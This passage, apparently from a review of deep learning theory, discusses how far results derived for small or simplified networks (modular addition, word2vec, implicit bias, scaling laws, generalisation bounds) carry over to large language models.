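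Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separately measured the influence of the examples and of the words' meaning in three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights. They calculated a margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the examples imply minus that of the other label. The examples raise this margin with both ordinary and swapped labels, while the meaning of the words raises it with ordinary labels and lowers it with swapped ones. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore the influence of the examples, and half the difference is the influence of meaning. For Llama-3.2-3B, these were about 2.7 and 2.2. The margin was about 4.9 with ordinary labels but only 0.5 with swapped ones, which makes the swapped label about 1.6 times as likely as the true one.

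They also traced which attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, produce the answer. Some heads copy labels from examples that resemble the new input, and others suppress labels. They found the same types of head in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The suppressing heads' effect on word meaning rose with the margin for swapped labels. This suggests that small models already have the mechanism and that the balance between copying and suppression changes, which is more gradual than an ability appearing only in large models.

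Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, give a derivation for a much simpler model. It is a one-layer transformer with linear attention, trained to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt, and the rank *r* of its main weight matrix stands in for size. The best such model uses only the *r* directions in which the inputs vary most. It scales each of them by

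N/((N + 1)λ + Λ),

where N is the number of examples in each training prompt, λ is the variance of the inputs in that direction, and Λ is their total variance.

Suppose there are ten examples and two directions, with variances 4 and 1. The scaling factors are 0.204 and 0.625, and a rank-1 model uses only the first direction, so random errors in the labels can affect its prediction through one direction instead of two. These errors add about 59% more variance to the rank-2 model's prediction than to the rank-1 model's. Shi and colleagues therefore expect noise to affect larger models more.

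This doesn't explain the swapped-label results, however. The linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of the labels in the prompt, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the sign of the prediction at any rank. The model contains no prior information about what a label means that the prompt would have to override.

### Grammar or surface cues

A language model can learn to recognise a grammatical feature without using it when a simpler cue works equally well. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), using 20 tasks in which a linguistic rule and a surface rule both fit the fine-tuning data. For example, the sentences in one class might all contain both an adjective and the word "the", while those in the other class contain neither. How the model then classifies a sentence with an adjective but no "the" shows which rule it learned.

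"Learning Which Features Matter" (Warstadt et al., 2020) compared RoBERTa models pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words with the public base model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. RoBERTa is a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. The models learned to represent linguistic features from little data, but needed far more before they preferred them to surface features. The public model did prefer them "with some regularity", but because no model was trained on an amount between 1 billion and 30 billion words, the results don't show where in that range the shift occurred.

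*Mini Minds* (2023) tested two small models on 11 of these tasks. The models were built for BabyLM, a competition that limits the amount of training text. The results suggest that one model, Bebeshka, tends to encode surface features. This fits the earlier finding, but the models were both small and trained on little text.

Warstadt and colleagues varied the amount of training text, so their result doesn't show a threshold in model size. The result also shows that it is risky to infer what a model will prefer from what it can represent, because a test for grammatical features inside a small model would have found them well before the model began to rely on them.

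### Rankings of architectures

Developers often compare architectures at small scale and then train the best one at large scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) tested this practice on ten architectures, including standard transformers, dynamic convolutions and MLP-Mixers (which use neither attention nor convolutions). The best architecture at one scale was not always the best at another.

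Such reversals can happen even if every architecture improves smoothly. Suppose the loss that more computation could still remove is 2C^(−0.10) for one architecture and 4C^(−0.15) for another, where C is the computation already used. At C = 1,000, the first has 1.00 left to remove and the second 1.42, so the first looks clearly better. The second overtakes it at C = 2²⁰, or about a million. This could be predicted from the rates of improvement, but only if they stay constant. Xiao's scaling curves placed one crossover more than ten times too late.

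A built-in bias can also matter less as data accumulate. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) measured how closely vision networks' internal responses matched those in the primate visual system. Convolutional networks matched fairly well even before training. Architectures with weaker built-in biases needed more data to reach the same level, but training on large datasets reduced the differences. Accuracy may not follow the same pattern as similarity to brains, but the results suggest why a small-scale comparison might favour an architecture whose advantage later shrinks.

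### Separating size from data

Isolating the effect of size is difficult even when researchers try to. Djolonga and colleagues compared how well three vision transformers estimated distances in street scenes, using a linear layer to read out their features. ViT-22B had a squared error of 0.039, compared with 0.053 for ViT-e, which has 3.9 billion weights and trained on the same images. Size is a reasonable explanation for that difference. ViT-L, trained on fewer images, had an error of 0.060, and they attribute its gap from ViT-e to the data. But ViT-L is also much smaller, with about 300 million weights, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of data from the effect of size.

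Comparing vision transformers of several sizes, trained on the same images with the same augmentation, would show how size affects shape bias. The networks in the table differ in all of these respects, so we can't tell from them how much of the rise from 22% to 87% is due to size.

Even when models are trained on the same text, a larger one usually reaches a lower loss, so a preference that depends on how well a model predicts will seem to depend on its size. Researchers could check this by comparing a small model at the end of training with a large one at the earlier point where it had the same loss. If the two have the same preference there, the difference at the end of training comes from how much each model has learned.

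The PaLM comparison is the clearest case of varying size with the data held fixed, but it leaves this possibility open. It also has only three sizes, with a nearly ninefold jump from 62 to 540 billion weights, so it cannot establish whether the models began to follow swapped labels gradually or suddenly.

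## Fourier features and other structures predicted from the data

For addition, unlike for the preferences above, researchers have both a theorem about what a small network should learn and a detailed account of what a large language model does. Addition is therefore one of the best available tests of transfer, and probably the most favourable one.

### Adding with angles

To add two numbers modulo p, you divide their sum by p and keep the remainder, as on a clock with p hours. If p is 7, then 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

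A network can do this by turning numbers into angles. If each step is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4°, then 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. Their sum is 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of 2. The network then scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and c's angle. The cosine is 1 when the angles match and smaller otherwise, so 2 gets the highest score.

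The method still works if every angle is multiplied by a whole number k that isn't a multiple of p, where p is prime. The score is then

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

For p = 7 there are three different frequencies, k = 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the scores for 5 + 4.

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
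| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Fourier features are internal features that vary like waves as the input number increases. A single wave puts the correct answer only 0.38 ahead of the next-best answer. Three waves together put it 3.5 ahead, or 1.17 per wave, because they all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

### What small networks learn, and why

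Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers trained on modular addition use this method. The researchers worked out the algorithm from the weights and activations, and confirmed it by deleting chosen waves inside the network. In training, the networks first memorised examples, then built the wave computation, and finally removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that grokking happens in this last stage. Grokking is a sudden improvement on held-out examples long after the network has fitted its training set.

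Waves aren't the only solution. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, constructed weights that get every example right without this wave structure, then proved that such weights have a smaller margin than the best possible. Their network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit adds one weight for a and one for b, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by a weight for each candidate answer c:

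(uₐ + v_b)² × w_c.

The square contains the product 2uₐv_b. If both weights follow waves of the same frequency, this product contains a wave in a + b, which the method needs. It also contains unwanted terms, but these cancel when several units use the same frequency with shifted starting points.

The proof relies on no pair of numbers in the addition table being special. Morwani and colleagues first looked for the units that contribute most to the average margin over all pairs, and found that the weights of these units are pure waves. They then combined the units so that every pair has the same margin, which makes the smallest margin equal to the average. No network of the same size has a larger average margin, so none can have a larger smallest margin. In every maximum-margin solution, each active unit uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one unit.

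The theorem has several assumptions:

- The network needs at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, which is 24 for p = 7.
- The training set contains every pair of numbers. The theorem therefore explains which weights a network uses to compute the right answers, but not how it generalises to pairs it hasn't seen.
- The size of the weights is measured by cubing the length of each unit's weight vector, adding up the cubes and taking the cube root. A unit's output also grows with the cube of its weights, so dividing a task among several identical units costs nothing. Under the ordinary Euclidean length, two identical units would produce only 0.71 times the output of one unit with the same total length.
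- Training minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on this size, and the penalty shrinks towards zero. The theorem describes the best weights for this objective and doesn't prove that gradient descent finds them.

In experiments, gradient descent approached the predicted margin. Morwani and colleagues also found wave-shaped weights in a ReLU network trained with an ordinary squared penalty, a case the theorem doesn't cover. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how the waves arise from random initial weights and attributes them to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which components that happen to start in a favourable state come to dominate during training.

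But the details vary even among small networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), networks with one hidden layer used every available frequency, as the theorem predicts, but Nanda and colleagues' transformers used only three to eight. Their modulus of 113 makes 56 frequencies available. Changing the training settings could also produce a qualitatively different mechanism.

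### How a language model adds

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around at p. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found waves in the outputs of both the attention layers and the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately), and showed that the models' answers depend on these waves. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), this and later work, including a 2025 study by Kantamneni and Tegmark, found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in models' representations of numbers. A wave with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it tracks the last digit.

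Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?", which require addition modulo 12. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February. Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, and the small networks suggest that the model would add by moving around this circle instead.

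They tested this by patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state on one question with the same part from another. When they patched the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they worked about as well as asking the question normally. Patching from a month question into an ordinary sum produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model never answered these sums with a month. It gave different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September, so at this stage it hadn't yet wrapped the sum around to a number from 1 to 12.

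Some of the model's mistakes also fit this account. It often gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", but its internal state contained the correct sum in 63% of patches from the month questions it got wrong.

The addition takes place mostly in 28 units of one feed-forward layer, about 0.2% of the units in that layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other units in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 units fall into six groups, one per period. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods 5 and 20 each produce their own angle for 2, since 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either number.

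A period of 100 would distinguish all the numbers below 100, but neighbouring numbers would be only 3.6° apart, giving them a cosine similarity of 0.998. A period of 2 puts them 180° apart. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two units with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, as one would expect if short periods make an approximate estimate more precise.

They also changed the model's answers by setting the angles directly, using directions they had found from ordinary sums alone. This worked for months, weekdays and hours, but only after they made the waves ten times as strong, so other features probably also contribute to the answer.

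| | Small networks | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Task in training | Addition modulo p | Predicting text |
| Periods | Set by p | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 |
| Wrapping around | Part of the addition | A later step |
| Numbers as angles | Yes | Yes |

The mechanism transfers to Llama. Both systems represent numbers as angles and combine several frequencies, and interventions show that both use these angles to get the answer. The formula doesn't transfer, because the theorem gives the wrong frequencies for Llama. Llama couldn't reliably do modular arithmetic even when Feucht and colleagues explicitly asked it to, using moduli of 7, 12 and 24.

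The evidence also describes the computation without explaining why the network learned it. Morwani and colleagues derive the waves from margin maximisation on a complete table of sums, but none of the experiments on Llama test whether margin maximisation contributed to its waves. Feucht and colleagues caution that the specific mechanism may not generalise beyond this one model.

### Word embeddings in closed form

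A second example comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. The word2vec method learns them by raising the inner product of two words' vectors when the words occur near each other and lowering it for randomly chosen pairs. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves a close approximation of this training exactly.

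Let P be how often two words occur together, Q how often they would do so by chance, and x the inner product of their vectors. Near x = 0, the loss for this pair is approximately proportional to

P(x²/4 − x) + Q(x²/4 + x),

which is smallest at x = 2(P − Q)/(P + Q). The target is therefore 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance, 0 for words that do so exactly as often as chance, and −2 for words that never do.

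If every pair also counts equally in the loss, training becomes a matrix factorisation problem like those in the section on low-rank solutions. The network must find vectors whose inner products match the table of targets as closely as possible. Training from very small weights again learns the strongest components first, which here are the table's eigenvectors, until it runs out of dimensions. One can therefore calculate the final vectors, up to a rotation, from word counts alone.

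Karkada, Simon and colleagues tested this on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional word vectors. They scored the vectors on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?"

| Method | Correct analogies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary word2vec | 68.0% |
| Approximate version, trained | 65.1% |
| Approximate version, calculated from word counts | 66.3% |
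| Closest 200-dimensional fit to the exact optimum of word2vec's loss | 8.4% |

The last row uses the table that would minimise word2vec's loss if the number of dimensions were unlimited. Its entries are logarithms of P/Q, which become hugely negative for pairs that almost never occur together, so a fit with few dimensions uses most of its capacity on those pairs. The approximate loss predicts the real vectors much better because it accounts for the limited number of dimensions throughout training. The derivation assumes that each word has the same vector whether it is the word being learned or the context. Its extension to random initial weights isn't yet rigorous.

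### From the calendar to a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used this result to explain why language models arrange months in a circle. They found that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January and March occur together about as often as June and August.

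A version with four seasons shows how this produces a circle. Suppose the target is 1 for each season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Autumn | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Winter | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

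Every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is a combination of (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which are a cosine and a sine sampled four times a year. The vectors for the seasons are therefore four points on a circle, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and their inner products reproduce the table exactly.

Any table with this shift symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors. For months, the relationship weakens roughly exponentially with distance, so the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes. The two largest components form the circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Historical years don't repeat, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them.

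The researchers estimated the rate of this decay from Wikipedia. The predicted shapes closely matched the representations of months and years in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2 billion weights. In word embeddings, the curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years break the symmetry. The match for a map of US states is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the theory's parameters by eye and left out Gemma's largest component, which reflected how the model splits state names into tokens.

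They also changed the data for the word embeddings by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to chance level. This removed the direct evidence of the calendar, yet the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and the months' relationships to such words are enough to recover the order of the months. Ten seasonal words were enough to do this, but number words such as "one" and "two" didn't work.

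This comes close to the strongest grade of transfer for the shape of these representations, since a formula based on word counts predicts the shape found in a language model. But the theory doesn't accurately predict the absolute sizes of the waves, even in word embeddings. It also gives each word a single vector, while a language model adjusts its representation to the context, for example to distinguish the month "May" from the verb. The evidence for Gemma is that the shapes match, which doesn't show that Gemma learned them by anything like matrix factorisation.

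Feucht and colleagues found that Llama represents the months as a circle when it reads a month's name. This circle is absent at the point where the model adds, and appears there only several layers later. A theory can therefore correctly predict a structure in a large model without predicting how the model solves a problem.

### Do the data decide?

One explanation for these successes is that the data, not the network, determine the solution. Both derivations rely on a symmetry. The addition table keeps its form if a and the answer both increase by one, and the calendar statistics stay the same if both months move forward by one. Waves are the patterns that keep their frequency under such shifts, so they are a natural solution for many kinds of learner. This would also explain why the periods in Llama, which learned from text that writes numbers in base ten, differ from those in small networks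 trained on tables that repeat every p numbers.

The data seem to determine the general form of the solution, while the architecture, loss and training procedure determine which version of it a network learns. Two ways of fitting the word counts from the same Wikipedia text scored 66.3% and 8.4% on analogies. On the same addition task, transformers used far fewer frequencies than simpler networks did, and changing the training settings could change the mechanism.

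Simon, Karkada and colleagues cite two studies on whether different models learn similar representations. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that language models' representations become more similar to those of vision models as the language models get larger and better. If all good models converge on one representation, results from one network should often hold in another. But Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that this apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity.

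Whether two networks appear to agree can depend on the measure. Suppose both place "cat" next to "dog", "car" next to "van" and "red" next to "blue", but one places the animals closer to the vehicles and the other places them closer to the colours. A measure that checks only each word's nearest neighbour would show perfect agreement, but one that compares all the distances would not. Anyone claiming that models converge therefore needs to specify which aspects of their representations become more alike.

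Comparing outputs avoids this problem. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2024) on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Convolutional networks and transformers produced nearly identical images when they started from the same noise. This is strong evidence that different architectures can learn almost the same function from the same data.

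Even if representations do converge, the data may not be the only cause. Theorists have proved that the implicit bias of SGD can make representations converge in deep linear networks, and in networks with random features, averaging over many features is enough to produce convergence. Most large models also share a training method, so similar biases, as well as similar data, could explain their similar solutions.

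The explanation based on data is most convincing where someone has identified the relevant structure and calculated its effect, as with calendars and number tables. Much of language lacks such a simple symmetry. For instance, concepts form hierarchies, such as dogs within mammals within animals, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues note that the geometric structure other researchers have found for these hierarchies is still unexplained.

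## Why the derivations stop before large networks

The derivations for number tables and calendars succeeded because someone could write down a symmetry in the data and a training problem simple enough to solve. Usually, neither can be written down for a large network. The cases so far run into five obstacles: equations that don't separate, preferences that no formula expresses, data that nobody can describe adequately, components that change one another's effects, and behaviours without a mathematical definition. Some results hold for networks of any size, but they don't determine which function a network learns.

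### Equations that no longer separate

Most exact solutions so far are for networks that are linear either in their inputs, like deep linear networks, or in their weights, like lazy networks. With the squared loss, a deep linear network's gradient depends on the data only through two tables of correlations, one among the inputs and one between inputs and outputs. These tables stay the same throughout training, which let Saxe and colleagues split the problem into components and solve each one separately. A lazy network's kernel is also fixed during training, so its problem can be split in the same way.

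In a ReLU network that learns features, the correlations that drive each training step change as the weights move. Only a hidden unit's active examples, those for which its weighted sum of inputs is positive, affect its weights, and changing the weights can change which examples are active. For 100 typical examples of ten numbers each, a single unit can have about 3.8 trillion different active sets. Each set has its own equation, and a solution must follow the unit from one equation to the next. With many units, each unit's equation also depends on errors that all the others help to produce.

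Theorists have solved some models that are nonlinear in both the inputs and the weights, but only with strong simplifications. Simon and colleagues list models with random Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on only a few input directions, as well as two-layer networks whose units square their input. The first of their ten open problems is to find a general solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning. Lyu and Li could prove their margin theorem for deep ReLU networks without such a model because the theorem describes only where training ends up.

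### A preference that no formula expresses

Most of the derivations are attempts to find a quantity, such as a norm, that training minimises among all perfect fits. Vardi and Shamir (2020) proved in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that no such quantity exists for a single ReLU unit.

Their ReLU unit has three weights that start at zero, and it trains on three examples under gradient flow with the squared loss. The inputs (3, −1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) have targets 16 and 18, so the first two weights must be 5 and −1 to fit them. The third input is (0, γ, γ), where γ can vary, and its target is 0. Since a ReLU turns any negative sum into 0, every weight vector (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits all three examples. The smallest of these vectors has s = 0, but training reaches it only when γ is 0.

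| Third input | Third weight after training |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| (0, 2, 2) | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| (0, 5, 5) | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

The second weight causes this by rising before it falls. While it is positive, the unit's output for the third example is too high, and gradient descent lowers the third weight to correct it. Once the second weight has fallen far enough, the sum for the third example turns negative and the unit outputs the desired 0. The third example then has no further effect, and the other two inputs have a zero in the third position, so the third weight stays where it is.

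Suppose some function R of the weights described the unit's preference, so that training always reached the perfect fit with the lowest R. The points (5, −1, s) fit all four versions of the data, and training reaches a different one in each version, so R must have the same lowest value at all four. Rotating the inputs rotates the solution with them, and scaling the desired outputs scales it. R therefore stays the same after a small sideways step from any weight vector, in any direction at right angles to it. Chains of such steps connect all directions and reach ever greater lengths. R also never falls below its starting value farther along a sideways line, so it can't vary between the points these chains connect. R must therefore have one value for all nonzero weights, which means it can't describe any preference.

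Razin and Cohen's counterexample ruled out norms as a description of the inductive bias in matrix factorisation, using a case where the weights grow without bound. Vardi and Shamir rule out every function of the weights, using a case where training converges to finite weights. Their result depends on the flat part of the ReLU. They prove that if the unit's output always rises with its summed input, even slightly, then any perfect fit that training converges to is the one nearest to the starting weights, as in a linear model.

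The theorem rules out an exact formula but not an approximate one. Under gradient flow, the weights of a ReLU unit never get farther from any set of weights that fits the data perfectly. If the unit's output for an example is higher than the fit's output, its weighted sum is higher too, and the correction moves the weights towards the fit. Training from zero therefore ends no farther from the smallest fit than it began, so the final weights have at most twice the norm of that fit. In the example with γ = 5, their norm is less than 0.1% larger, so the minimum-norm solution is a close approximation there.

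Vardi and Shamir extended the result to a two-layer network with one hidden ReLU unit, relying on an assumption that they supported with simulations. In this network, a function of the weights can capture only a preference for the two layers' weights to be equal in size. They suggest looking for approximate formulas, or for formulas that also depend on the data. A data-dependent formula always exists trivially, because for each dataset it can assign 0 to the solution that training finds and 1 to all others. Such formulas would be useful only if they were much simpler than running the training.

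### Data without an adequate description

If the preference depends on the data, then predicting it for a language model requires a mathematical description of language. Neural scaling laws illustrate how hard this is to provide. A language model's loss approaches its lowest possible value roughly as a power of the number of training tokens. Researchers routinely measure the exponent, but Simon and colleagues say that no theory can reliably predict it across realistic settings.

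Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted it in a limited setting from two properties of the text. One is how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance. The strongest correlation between tokens *n* apart falls roughly as n^(−β). The other is how much a longer context helps predict the next token. The uncertainty left after seeing *n* previous tokens approaches its final value roughly as n^(−γ).

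A model trained on P tokens can only learn correlations that stand out from random noise, which has a size of about 1/√P. Correlations at distance *n* stand out once P exceeds about n^(2β), so the usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within this range, the remaining loss comes mainly from the context beyond it. The loss above its final value then falls as

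P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-style transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple stories generated by language models, and on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. They also tested Llama-style transformers on TinyStories.

| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from the benefit of context | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, from correlations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
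| Exponent fitted to the first eight points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, using twice as much context takes about 3.4 times as much text, and ten times as much text cuts the loss that more data could still remove by about 35%. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths coincide after rescaling by γ and β. They largely did, although for the Llama-style model on TinyStories the match looked best at a value of β well below the measured one.

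No one adjusted the exponents to fit the loss curves, which makes this much stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards. However, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because counting long contexts in the text is impractical. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ describes the data. The central estimate of γ for WikiText-103 comes from only three points.

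The formula also depends on the network. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to learn too slowly within the usable context, and that slower rate would then determine the exponent. In their transformers, the losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens fell faster than the overall loss, as the theory requires. They tested usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, with enough model size and computation that only the data limited the loss. Whether the formula holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens is unknown.

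Even a correct exponent describes only how fast the average loss falls. Two statistics were enough to predict something that narrow, but predicting how a model answers a particular kind of question would presumably require a much more detailed description of the text.

### Parts that change one another's effects

A theorem usually isolates one component, such as depth or the optimiser, and holds the rest fixed. This is often not enough to predict how a whole network behaves, because the effects of different components don't simply add up. In Xiao's language model, for example, an L2 penalty and weight decay each lowered the loss, but together they raised it slightly. Separate theories of the two penalties would have predicted that the combination lowered it.

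Rules for training have the same problem. With SGD, the learning rate should double when the batch size doubles. Simon and colleagues report that for optimisers like Adam, Malladi and colleagues (2022) derived an increase by a factor of √2 instead. A rule for batch size therefore has to specify the optimiser, and the best learning rate may also depend on the network's width and depth.

If a training recipe has ten components with two options each, there are 1,024 possible recipes. Testing each change on its own takes ten comparisons with a baseline, but any of the 45 pairs of changes might interact, and so might larger groups. Transformers have more than ten such choices. Simon and colleagues note that one can enlarge attention by adding heads, making each head bigger or lengthening the context. In layers that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts, one can also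 vary the number, size and sparsity of the experts. The result of scaling several of these at once can depend on their ratios, as it can with width and depth.

The effects of some components can be separated from the rest. μP largely removes the effect of width on the best learning rate, and in full-batch training a curvature penalty can represent the effect of large steps. Simon and colleagues hope to keep eliminating hyperparameters in this way until few or none are left. This may work for the settings of one architecture, but each new component requires a new analysis, and so far developers have changed their training recipes faster than theorists have analysed them.

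### Behaviours without a formula

Users and developers often care about properties such as honesty, which nobody can write as a function of a network's weights. A derivation can show that training minimises a norm because a norm has an exact definition. Defining honesty exactly would require identifying what a model represents as true and what its text asserts, then comparing the two for every possible conversation. Simon and colleagues make the same point with the simpler example of telling pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. Nobody can write down a formula that does this, which is why people use deep learning for the task.

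The share of true answers a model gives to a fixed list of questions is well defined, but a theorem about that share wouldn't be a theorem about honesty, because a model could score well by learning the answers to those questions. Defining honesty through the model's internal features doesn't yet work either, because "feature" has no agreed formal definition. Finding one is another of Simon and colleagues' open problems. Modular addition avoided these problems because the correct behaviour was itself a formula.

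### Why generalisation bounds do not fill the gap

Generalisation bounds seem to offer a way around these obstacles. They guarantee a limit on how far a network's error on new data can exceed its training error, without requiring anyone to work out what the network learned. Most bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that the training error is close to the error on new data for every function in some set at once. The guarantee then covers whichever of these functions training selects.

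*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) found that several of these bounds got worse with more data. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST with one example per step, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where *m* is the number of training examples, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^(0.68). With four times as many examples, the error fell by about 45% but the bounds became at least 2.5 times as large. The bounds depend on quantities that grew with the training set, such as the distance of the weights from their starting values. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

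They then proved that for some classifiers no bound of this type can work. In their simplest case, each input contains a few numbers that indicate its class and a huge number of random noise values. A linear classifier's weights start at zero, and one gradient step per example adds that example's input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The informative part contributes 4 to every example's score. The noise part contributes about 32 to the score of each training example, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. It contributes almost nothing to the score of a new example, whose noise doesn't match anything in the weights. Training examples therefore score about 36 and new ones about 4, and the classifier gets nearly all of them right.

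Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes their scores to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. The reversed dataset is just as likely as the original, because noise values of either sign are equally likely. A uniform guarantee must therefore also cover this classifier on the reversed dataset, where its error is 100% instead of nearly zero. This makes the guaranteed gap almost 100%, which is useless, even if the set contains only the classifiers that training finds, all of which generalise well.

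Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which learned to tell apart points on two spheres with radii of 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points but made few errors on random new ones. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that large networks generally learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training examples. Their theorem covers particular cases, and they don't rule out that uniform convergence could work for networks trained with weight decay.

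Compression gives bounds that are small enough to mean something for language models. Suppose a classifier has a description of C bits, in a code chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new data exceeds its error on *n* independent training examples by at most

√((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A model compressed to one megabyte has a description of 8 million bits. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives about 17, which is meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 1. With 10 billion examples, it gives about 0.017.

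*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first meaningful bounds of this kind for language models, including some with over 800 million weights. It counted each document as one example, so *n* was small and the models had to be compressed severely.

Lotfi, Wilson and colleagues (2024) report in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the compressed models that met such bounds produced ungrammatical text. They obtained meaningful bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the formula above doesn't apply to them directly, but a larger *n* helps in the same way.

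These bounds show that a compressed model's average performance isn't just a result of memorising its training data, but they don't identify the function it learned. Two models with the same compressed size and the same training loss get the same bound, even if they give different answers. A bound on the average also doesn't restrict what a model does on rare inputs, such as Reizinger and colleagues' rule-breaking strings.

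The bounds also do not explain why training finds a compressible model, because researchers measure the compressed size only after training. Simon and colleagues, citing Finzi and colleagues (2025), find it plausible that learning is a form of compression. But they say this view leaves open how the architecture and the training procedure produce the compression.

### What one can derive at any size

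Some exact results do hold for networks of any size. The simplest concerns two weights, *a* and *b*, whose product is the network's output for an input of 1. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to that product. Gradient flow then gives

da/dt = −bg and db/dt = −ag, so

d(a² − b²)/dt = 2a(−bg) − 2b(−ag) = 0.

The loss and the desired output affect the equations only through g, which cancels, so the difference a² − b² never changes, whatever they are. If training starts at (5, 0.2), the difference stays at 24.96. If the data also require a product of 10 and training reaches a perfect fit, it ends at about (5.34, 1.87).

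The same argument works for each hidden unit of a deep ReLU network that has no bias terms. Gradient flow conserves the sum of the unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights, a result that Vardi and Shamir credit to Du and colleagues (2018). Simon and colleagues explain that such laws come from symmetries. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output, so the loss has no slope in that direction.

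Transformers also have symmetries. Adding the same number to every token's score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so if the last layer adds a trainable constant to each score, gradient flow keeps the sum of these constants fixed. Similarly, if a normalisation layer cancels the effect of rescaling the preceding weights, gradient flow keeps the norm of those weights fixed.

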